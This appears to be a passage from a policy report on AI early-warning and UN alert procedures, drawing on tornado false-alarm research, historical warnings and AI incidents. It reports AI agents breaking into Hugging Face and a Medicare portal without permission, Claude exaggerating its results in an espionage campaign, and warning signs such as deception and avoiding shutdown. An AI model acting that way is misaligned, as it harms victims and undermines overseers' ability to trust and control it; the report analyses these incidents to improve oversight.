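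The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions have drawbacks and risks of their own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong version of the principle, taken literally, forbids everything, including precautions, because every option is risky. If hospitals respond to an alert by switching off an AI system that helps doctors read scans, some patients may get a diagnosis too late. In the Hugging Face breach, the safety filters on commercial AI models, themselves a precaution, blocked the company's investigators from analysing the attack.

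This objection is strong against bans and long shutdowns, which are expensive and hard to reverse. It is much weaker when the sender asks security teams to check their logs, in a technical notice that can be withdrawn the next day. Even a cautious critic could accept such a notice at a probability of 14%. The burden of an alert depends on the recommended action, so an alert about the hospital intrusions could recommend closing remote logins at once but leaving the scan-reading systems running until there was evidence that they were involved.

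## What harm can an alarm without evidence do?

A sender who follows the cost-loss rule will raise many false alarms, and if people stop responding after several of them, the warnings may protect nobody. Studies of American tornadoes suggest that false alarms can weaken the response, though the evidence is mixed and the effect is far smaller than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. An alarm can also do immediate harm by setting off an expensive or dangerous response. A further problem with AI is that many of the warnings come from companies that sell the technology they are warning about.

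### Do people stop listening?

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms: no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used differences in this share between places to test whether false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. They compared the casualties of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for factors such as storm strength. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit.

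Casualty figures can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 storms or warnings. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. The estimate implies that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of acting by about 18%.

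But the same people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their beliefs about the frequency also didn't predict what they did, which is odd because people who have stopped heeding warnings after too many false alarms ought to remember them. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

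Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and whether its residents had taken precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken precautions. 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess it.

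Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers looked. In the southeastern survey, the average county had a false-alarm share of almost 90%, and about 30% of the respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Researchers can't easily detect the effect of frequent false alarms if nearly everybody in the sample hears them. The studies also measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which they may misremember. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter's statistics didn't capture.

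People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a danger that didn't develop as predicted, and 35% described a warning issued without good reason. A family that watches a funnel cloud pass a few miles away may consider it a narrow escape, while the weather service records a false alarm.

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher controls the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 of imaginary money on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised some groups to salt once the chance of freezing reached 10%, and others only once it reached 20%, 30% or 40%.

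LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the detailed results for 354 students. The share of false alarms fell from 68% with the most cautious advice to 53% with the least cautious, but the least cautious advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, while the most cautious missed none. Both extremes led to worse decisions than the levels of caution in between, and small reductions in false alarms made no significant difference.

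Telling participants the chance of frost along with the advice helped more reliably. It reduced their average expected cost from $1,052 to $1,002 a night, compared with $920 for perfect use of the best advice. They also followed the advice more often and trusted it slightly more. Students playing for a few dollars are weak evidence of how a health minister would respond, but the result supports publishing a probability with an alert instead of waiting until the sender is sure.

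People can tire of warnings even when the danger is real. Researchers estimated that public alerts and government communication prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but that the alerts became less effective over time (University of Michigan, *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine*, 2023). Failing to warn people can also reduce their trust. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced people's trust in the weather service.

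None of these studies settles how governments would react to false alarms about AI. A tornado-prone county may receive a dozen warnings in five years, and residents can see whether a tornado came. An international body might send only two or three AI alerts in its first year, so one conspicuous mistake would make up much of its record, and most recipients could not check whether the danger had been real. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, because this can reduce scepticism about both the message and its sender. For AI, that would mean publishing what the sender knew when it sent the alert and why the alert was wrong.

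### Swine flu and L'Aquila

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine virus that appeared to resemble the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that about 200 other soldiers had caught it. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

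Nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base by the time vaccinations started in October, and the epidemic never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December, because doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated the risk at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all.

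The original warning was reasonable, given what a repeat of 1918 could have done. The harm came from the government's decision to vaccinate people before it knew whether the virus would spread. The next health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to study what had happened, and they criticised officials for deciding to make a vaccine and to use it at the same time. Manufacturers had to start in the spring, but the government could have stored the doses and waited. Officials had also not agreed on what evidence would make them stop, or told Ford plainly how likely an epidemic was.

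In the imagined case of AI agents in hospital networks, hospitals could do the equivalent of storing the vaccine by getting paper records ready at once but switching to them only if the evidence grew stronger.

Officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila made the opposite error in 2009, after small tremors had worried residents for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had frightened people further by predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists don't consider reliable. The government's commission on major risks met in the city on 31 March. Shortly before, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people could relax with a glass of wine.

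Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance, although local families traditionally slept outside after strong tremors. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeals court acquitted the scientists two years later but upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis.

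No seismologist could have predicted the earthquake. Small tremors raise the chance of a large one, but the chance for that week was probably still below 1%, too low to justify evacuating a city. The officials could have told people this. Instead, they tried to counter a false alarm with another unsupported claim.

The sender of an AI alert would be tempted to promise too much when withdrawing it. Astronomers had measured an asteroid's orbit, so in 2025 they could announce that it would miss the Earth. An organization that finds no AI agents in hospital logs may have missed some, so it should report only that it found none when it gives the all-clear.

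### A spy campaign that outsiders couldn't check

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to break into computer networks. Anthropic said in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected the operation in mid-September. It claimed that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, and that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

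Security researchers complained that they had little to check. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont told CyberScoop that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own logs. He added that the techniques were all available off the shelf. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the attackers and that no government had publicly confirmed its conclusion. Another critic, in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that Anthropic had spent the report showing off what its AI could do for intruders.

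This criticism is largely right if the report is judged as a warning. A bank's head of security could learn from it that AI-run attacks were possible, but not how to check whether her bank was a victim. Anthropic had contacted the organisations it knew about and worked with the authorities, but that didn't help any victims it had missed. It could have sent technical details to security teams under a restricted label.

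The missing evidence didn't mean that Anthropic invented the event. Anthropic even reported that Claude had often exaggerated its results and that some of the passwords it claimed to have stolen didn't work, which made the story less dramatic. The claim that an AI agent could carry out most of an intrusion also became much easier to believe in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing each step. But that attack provides no evidence that China was behind the earlier one, and outsiders still depend mainly on Anthropic's word for that.

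### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

OpenAI gave a different kind of warning in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It rated the system's biological and chemical capability as "High", which under OpenAI's rules meant the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the company said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" of this and had chosen the rating as a precaution.

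Because of the rating, the system had to refuse suspicious requests, and experts reviewed those it flagged. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing the system without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works on nuclear and biological risks, agreed, and its *Risky Business* recommended the precautionary rating as an example to other developers.

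The best experiment on the question came out seven months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

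Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group, and generally got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

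The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also left out steps a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, and simplified others. They warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

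The result is also old by the standards of AI, since participants used models from mid-2025, the same generation as ChatGPT agent, and developers have released several generations since. Newer evidence from laboratories is scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. That trial's result was not statistically significant, and the company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

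Novices seem to gain much more from AI when they work at a computer than in a laboratory. A study that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares with the laboratory trial found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biological questions as novices with only the internet. That study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The gap between the two results suggests that manual skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025, and that developers who test only written answers may overstate the danger.

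The laboratory trial therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's rating was a false alarm. The rating was easy to defend because its consequences were limited. Some biologists probably had legitimate questions refused, but no laboratory had to close. If the same evidence had led a government to ban AI from biology, the decision would have looked more like the vaccination campaign of 1976. Citing the trial as proof that AI can't help a terrorist repeats the mistake made in L'Aquila.

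### Harms peculiar to AI alerts

An alert that contains the exact wording that gets past a model's safety training can help imitators the same evening, as a description of a software flaw can. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the risks of publishing their study before it came out, and somebody should do the same for an alert, but within an hour. This risk doesn't justify leaving out all technical detail. The network address of an attacker's server, for example, helps defenders search their logs and teaches imitators almost nothing. Silence also benefits attackers who already know the method, because their victims don't know about it.

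Investors may react before anybody can check the facts. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes until officials denied the story. An official alert that named a large AI company would be more credible and could cost its shareholders billions. If the alert were wrong, the price would probably recover, but people who had sold in the meantime would not get their money back. The sender can reduce the damage by publishing to everyone at once and stating what is unconfirmed. Keeping the danger secret can also do harm, since employees and officials who know about it could sell their shares to people who don't.

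The complaint about incumbents is that frightening reports lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Meta had released open models, so he wasn't neutral either. The spies had used Claude, a closed model, which makes the case hard to use as an argument against open ones. Anthropic could reply that it detected the spies and closed their accounts, which no developer could have done with an open model.

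A warning can be true even if the person giving it has something to gain, but that motive is a good reason to have someone else check it. The UN's Panel has no model to sell, and it could assess whether an attack happened separately from which law would prevent the next one. If the Panel kept quiet about a dangerous flaw in an open model for fear of helping incumbents, the small companies and public agencies that use the model would suffer first.

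A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use the model for spam and disinformation. The decision brought the company much publicity. In November, it released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since seen such warnings as advertising, sometimes with good reason.

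But companies also disclose things that embarrass them. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by admitting that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal. If the public treats every disclosure as a sales pitch, companies have less reason to make any. A fairer test is whether a warning gives enough facts for others to disprove it if it is wrong. Anthropic's espionage report largely failed this test. OpenAI's detailed account of the Hugging Face breach did much better, since outside researchers could compare it with agent transcripts.

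The most serious harm may be that an alert speeds up a race between countries. If the UN warned that a Chinese laboratory had built a model that could disable power grids, some people in Washington would conclude that the United States needed one too. Similarly, American officials in the late 1950s feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" helped to justify a large build-up. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles, but the American build-up continued.

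A sender can make this reaction less likely by describing a failure rather than an achievement, since few governments would envy a laboratory that had lost control of its agents. This won't always work, because the same event can show both that a model is dangerous and that it is very capable. But the missile gap is a weak argument for saying nothing, because Soviet secrecy had allowed American officials to imagine hundreds of missiles. They stopped believing in the gap only when they could count the missiles.

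## Would governments and companies act on a UN alert?

Recipients may ignore even a correct alert. Studies of wars and natural disasters describe many warnings that arrived in time but led to no response. In February 2026, most states that voted supported the members of the UN's scientific Panel on AI, but the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, voted against them. Companies often have commercial reasons to hide the facts needed for an alert. Most of the poorest countries seem to have no team that could act on one.

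### Why do people with a warning fail to act?

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN's peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York that a militia informant had described hidden weapons and an order to register all Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but UN officials refused and told him to inform Rwanda's president and three Western embassies instead. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people.

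The officials had some reason to doubt the source, since Dallaire himself had written in his cable that the informant might be setting a trap. They also lacked a plan, because the peacekeepers were few and lightly armed, and UN headquarters thought a raid would exceed their mandate. The governments that could have sent more troops preferred to wait. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Somalia three months earlier, and the US government did not want another dangerous mission in Africa.

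In a 1997 study for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, the political scientists Alexander George and Jane Holl pointed out that leaders who take a warning seriously may still wait, because every option may be unpleasant. If a leader acts early, voters see the drawbacks but can't see the disaster that she prevented. Christoph Meyer and colleagues argued in 2010 that a warning is an attempt to persuade, so its effect depends on whether the recipients trust the sender as well as on the evidence.

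Hindsight makes failures to act on warnings look simpler than they were. Researchers usually start from a catastrophe and look for the warnings that came before it, but officials at the time also received many warnings about wars that never happened. Still, doubt about the source can't explain every case. Governments that failed to prepare for the coronavirus in February 2020 had little reason to doubt WHO's reports that it existed. Better evidence in an alert would reduce doubt, but it would do little to make a recipient act if they have no plan or gain by waiting.

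The UN's programme for natural hazards, Early Warnings for All, treats preparation as part of the warning system, so a country with excellent radar but no shelters would have an incomplete system. Secretary-General António Guterres launched the programme in 2022 to cover everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. Its four parts are understanding the risks, monitoring and forecasting hazards, sending out warnings, and preparing people to respond.

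Bangladesh shows why the last part matters. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. According to a later survey, more than 90% of people in the area had known the storm was coming, but only about 1% had taken refuge in solid buildings. Bangladesh has since built thousands of shelters and trained volunteers to go door to door. Before Cyclone Amphan in May 2020, the government moved more than two million people, and fewer than 30 people died in the country. The two storms differed, and Amphan did most of its damage in India, but this can hardly explain the whole difference in deaths.

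### Who trusts the sender?

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the United States requested the vote and that only the United States and Paraguay opposed the appointments. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about 60% of the UN's members voted in favour.

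The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the Panel went well beyond what the UN was entitled to do. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the selection of the members opaque. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

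An alert binds nobody, so the objection about authority has little force against it. The objection about influence is stronger. If the Panel warned about an American model during a trade dispute, officials in Washington could point to its Chinese and Russian members, and the presence of two Americans might not reassure them. Ukraine abstained for a similar reason. It objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, citing a possible conflict of interest over his links to a large state-owned bank.

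Britain's representative urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. If the Panel did this before its first alert, a suspicious government could at least check whether the members had followed their own rules.

The United States has shown some willingness to discuss AI dangers. It proposed the incident channel with China and sent its treasury secretary to a meeting on AI safety in Paris in November. American security agencies might therefore use the technical details of a UN alert even if the White House dismissed the sender. A larger difficulty is that an alert about an American company's agents may depend on facts that only the company or its government has. A government that rejects the UN's role is unlikely to press the company to share them with the UN.

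China voted for the Panel and asked it to make capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) a "core issue". At the Security Council in September, its ambassador asked for emergency response mechanisms. This support has so far required little of China, because no UN body can demand logs from a Chinese developer.

Developing countries have worried more about being left out. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked that they be fairly included in decisions about AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some of these governments had been suspicious of the word "safety". They asked whether rich countries were using safety as a reason to keep a powerful technology from them, as some thought the treaty against the spread of nuclear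 weapons had done. Dwan now sees more agreement that AI safety and risk management need discussion.

An alert about an open-weight model could easily revive this suspicion. A small company in Nairobi may use the model because it is free, and a warning to stop using it could look like an advertisement for expensive American products. The alert would be easier to accept if African experts had helped check it and it suggested a way to keep using the model safely.

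### Three calls in nine weeks

Between September and November 2026, three groups of leaders published appeals on AI safety. All three asked for more openness about incidents, but the Paris appeal went furthest towards an alert system.

On 21 September, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee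 AI development*, 2026).

The Finnish–Norwegian text does not mention alerts or warnings to governments. A meeting of states could follow an alert, but diplomats need days to assemble, and somebody would have to tell them that a threshold had been crossed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the call set no thresholds and was not binding, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

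The Paris Call of 9 November, reproduced in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describes rapid alert systems as "essential". The signatories want to build these systems on existing cybersecurity arrangements. They also see value in sharing timely information on serious incidents and on "precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to include near misses.

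The Paris text does not specify who would send an alert, what would trigger it or how soon it must go out. It envisages companies and governments sharing information, both with each other and among themselves, but gives the UN no role in this. The signatories promised only to explore whether a new mechanism is needed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks force.

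The Paris Call still has useful signatories. Nine companies signed at once, including Anthropic, Microsoft, and OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had been on opposite sides of the July breach. Google, Meta and xAI were not on that first list. Nine governments signed, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States was not one of them, although its treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that by 20 November the Paris Call had 17 states and 10 developers, and the Finnish–Norwegian call had 32 states and the European Commission.

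Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the third meeting in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports his argument that greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Countries can still learn from this information months later, but an alert needs it on the first day.

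The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters beforehand that countries could use the proposed framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was not a treaty or a regulation. The hosts issued a "Call to Action", which Berliner Zeitung described as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. The newspaper found no evidence of pledges from the US or China, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

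The timetable is also uncertain. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he will ask his successor to pay particular attention to AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he asked states to "begin discussions", and states that haven't begun could struggle to finish in a year.

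### What do companies gain by staying silent?

A company whose AI agents have broken into someone else's network has several reasons to keep quiet about it. The victims' lawyers can use a detailed report in court. Customers may leave, perhaps for a competitor that has hidden similar incidents. A description of an unfixed flaw can help attackers, and the logs may show how the company trains and tests its models.

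Trade secrets are the weakest of these reasons in the case of an alert. Other possible victims need to know what the agents did, where they connected from and whether anybody has stopped them. None of this requires revealing the model's weights or training methods. Outside investigators need much more, so OpenAI gave METR and Redwood selected transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

Liability is harder to deal with. As an invented example, suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs $300 million if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding costs $60 million on average, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. Reporting becomes cheaper when the chance of discovery exceeds one third.

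cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, who argues that a global agreement would take years, while prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour. Such penalties would probably make companies more careful, but they would also give companies more reason to hide the incidents that still happen. Suppose the law adds $200 million to the cost of the incident, whether the company reports it or is caught hiding it. Reporting now costs $300 million and being caught costs $500 million, so the chance of discovery must exceed 60% before reporting is cheaper. A separate penalty for concealment avoids this problem.

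Lawmakers can also make reporting less risky. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An equivalent for AI could encourage companies to report near misses without freeing them from liability for serious harm.

The Paris Call would mainly raise the chance of discovery. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who report serious risks, and developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders but did not settle who would pay. Mottley said in Bridgetown that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, went further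 than his own declaration and argued in a video message that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Losing access to the European market would cost a company far more than most lawsuits.

A developer that receives an alert faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Searching its logs for a particular pattern takes little effort, and its managers may want to know whether their agents are operating outside the company's control. But a search may turn up an incident that the company must report by law, so a cautious lawyer could advise waiting for firmer evidence. If an alert went to every developer on the same day, a company that did not answer would at least stand out.

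### A country with no response team

Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill cited the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 as showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams help organisations contain cyberattacks and repair the damage. The World Bank classes roughly 85 countries as high-income, which works out to almost six teams each and suggests that the count includes teams at companies and universities as well as national ones. Even if each of the six teams in low-income countries is in a different country, about 19 of the roughly 25 countries in that group have none.

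Suppose the alert about AI agents in hospital networks reaches the health ministry of one of those 19 countries. Nobody there can search the hospitals' logs, so the ministry can't tell whether the agents are already inside. It can still ask the hospitals to disable remote logins, back up patient records offline, and prepare paper forms. It can also ask the foreign companies that run the hospitals' software to look for intruders. A team from a neighbouring country might help if the two governments have already agreed on who pays and which systems the team may access.

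The same step can harm a poor hospital more than a rich one. If the poor hospital's only radiologist works abroad and reads scans over the internet, closing the remote login leaves patients without a diagnosis. Officials there would want to know how likely the danger is before ordering this, and they have fewer experts to ask.

Responding to other alerts takes much less technical skill. If callers are using a president's cloned voice to keep people from voting, the election commission mainly needs to get a denial on the radio. But a notice that a model has passed a capability threshold would be almost useless to the ministry unless it explained what to do.

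Mottley wants governments to require an off-switch in the AI systems they buy. This would give a small country a simple way to respond to an alert about a product it uses. It would not stop an agent run by someone else, as in the hospital case. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, may also have trouble getting a large company to change its contract. Several Caribbean governments buying together would have a better chance.

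Countries without response teams may also be best placed to notice some dangers. According to Berliner Zeitung, panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria pointed out that AI models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety filter that works in English may fail in one of these languages, and testers in California are unlikely to discover this. Local experts could discover it if they had the means to test models and someone to report problems to.

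Guterres wants to strengthen this local testing. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for building AI skills now has 27 centres in five regions. Guterres has also proposed a global fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors. Even if the money arrives, training experts and buying computers will take years. A ministry could appoint a duty officer with a list of the hospitals' telephone numbers much sooner.

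## How could a UN alert procedure for AI work?

The UN could write most of an AI alert procedure in a few pages, because health agencies, astronomers and security teams have already tried out the parts. The procedure would have to specify who may report a danger, who checks the report, who signs the alert and how the sender withdraws it. Proposals for the UN's scientific Panel on AI cover fast reports but leave most of these questions open. The hardest question is whether the scientists who assess AI for the world's governments should also issue alerts.

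### What others have proposed

A March 2025 draft of the Panel's founding resolution called for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". The text the UN General Assembly adopted that August contains no such phrase, and the Panel decides for itself how quickly to write a thematic brief.

Morse and colleagues built their white paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative around the draft. They wanted four working groups that would meet every two weeks and report every six months. Each group's chair would have the final say on which urgent topics its ad hoc reports covered. They wrote that the groups would decide by consensus but elsewhere mentioned a two-thirds majority for approving reports, so it's unclear how long one reluctant expert could delay a report. The only time limit they set was that an ad hoc report should take less than six months.

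The AI Policy Lab (2025), a Swedish research group, recommended flexible working groups that could give rapid advice on urgent problems, with a separate board to oversee and peer-review their work. The Assembly allowed for working groups but did not create such a board.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued for two tracks. The UN would run a broad assessment in which every government had a stake. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on the most advanced systems, and could work faster because governments had less say in it. The Panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly form these two tracks, although Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both. Both tracks produce assessments rather than alerts. But one body can't easily be both fast and acceptable to everyone,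 and that reason for separating them applies even more strongly to alerts.

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they asked for a formal channel from the Panel to the Dialogue's negotiators before May 2027. They also wanted somebody to monitor and report incidents that arise "after deployment". The Hugging Face breach happened during a company's internal test, so a rule with that wording might not have covered it. The Paris Call of November 2026 describes rapid alert systems as essential but does not specify who would run them.

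### Who may raise a concern?

The UN could accept reports only from governments, which would limit the number of reports and give each one an official sender. But under that rule, the UN would have learned late about both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. Hugging Face, a victim, was a company, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach weeks after OpenAI did.

It makes more sense to let anyone report and to filter reports by content. A report would count if it contained something an outsider could check, such as a server log or the name of a victim who could be reached by phone. An anonymous claim that a laboratory had lost control of a model would stay on file until someone supplied such evidence. Company employees may have the best information, but only national law, not the UN, can protect them from dismissal or a lawsuit.

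Industry contacts need to be available at any hour. Morse and colleagues proposed an industry council that would meet at least three times a year, which is often enough to discuss trends but not to respond to an incident.

### What starts the clock?

The sender could decide case by case whether to issue an alert, or publish a trigger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes several warning signs that could serve as triggers, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and "unauthorized resource acquisition", in which an AI system obtains access or permissions that nobody gave it. The last is the easiest to use, because the owner of the computer system that the AI entered can often see it in the logs. To recognise deception, an outsider would also need to know what the AI had been told to do and what it had found out.

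The Panel's own framework would be harder to apply. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers have long warned that people could lose control of a system that has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it and operates in an environment that allows it. In the Hugging Face case, nobody outside OpenAI independently examined the agents' goal until late August.

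Mild forms of all these signs turn up regularly in laboratory tests, so a trigger also needs some measure of importance. The UN could adapt WHO's four questions for unfamiliar diseases:

1. Has the event harmed somebody outside the organisation that runs the AI system, or could it easily have done so?
2. Is it unusual?
3. Could the same thing happen in other countries?
4. Could it still be going on?

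Three "yes" answers would require someone to check the report, but not to send an alert. Calls using cloned voices before an election would qualify for a check even though they are no longer unusual. The hijacked German wiki would also qualify, but the person on duty could close that case with a sentence explaining why it needed no alert.

### Who checks the report?

The Panel has no laboratory and no right to see companies' files. Government AI institutes have the skills to investigate and sometimes have access to companies' files. Morse and colleagues suggested making the British institute vice-chair of a working group on AI risks. However, China might not accept a British finding about a Chinese model, and the United States might not accept a Chinese finding about an American model. Independent groups such as METR can help, but they depend on companies to hand over their records.

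On the first day, checking can mean just phoning the victim to ask what it has found. Before issuing a public message, the sender should look for two sources with separate evidence, such as the victim's logs and the developer's. Two institutes in different countries could also serve as the two sources if they didn't both rely on the same file.

Panel members who work for the company concerned should not take part in this. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. A member who steps aside could still help by telling colleagues whom to call.

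### Who signs?

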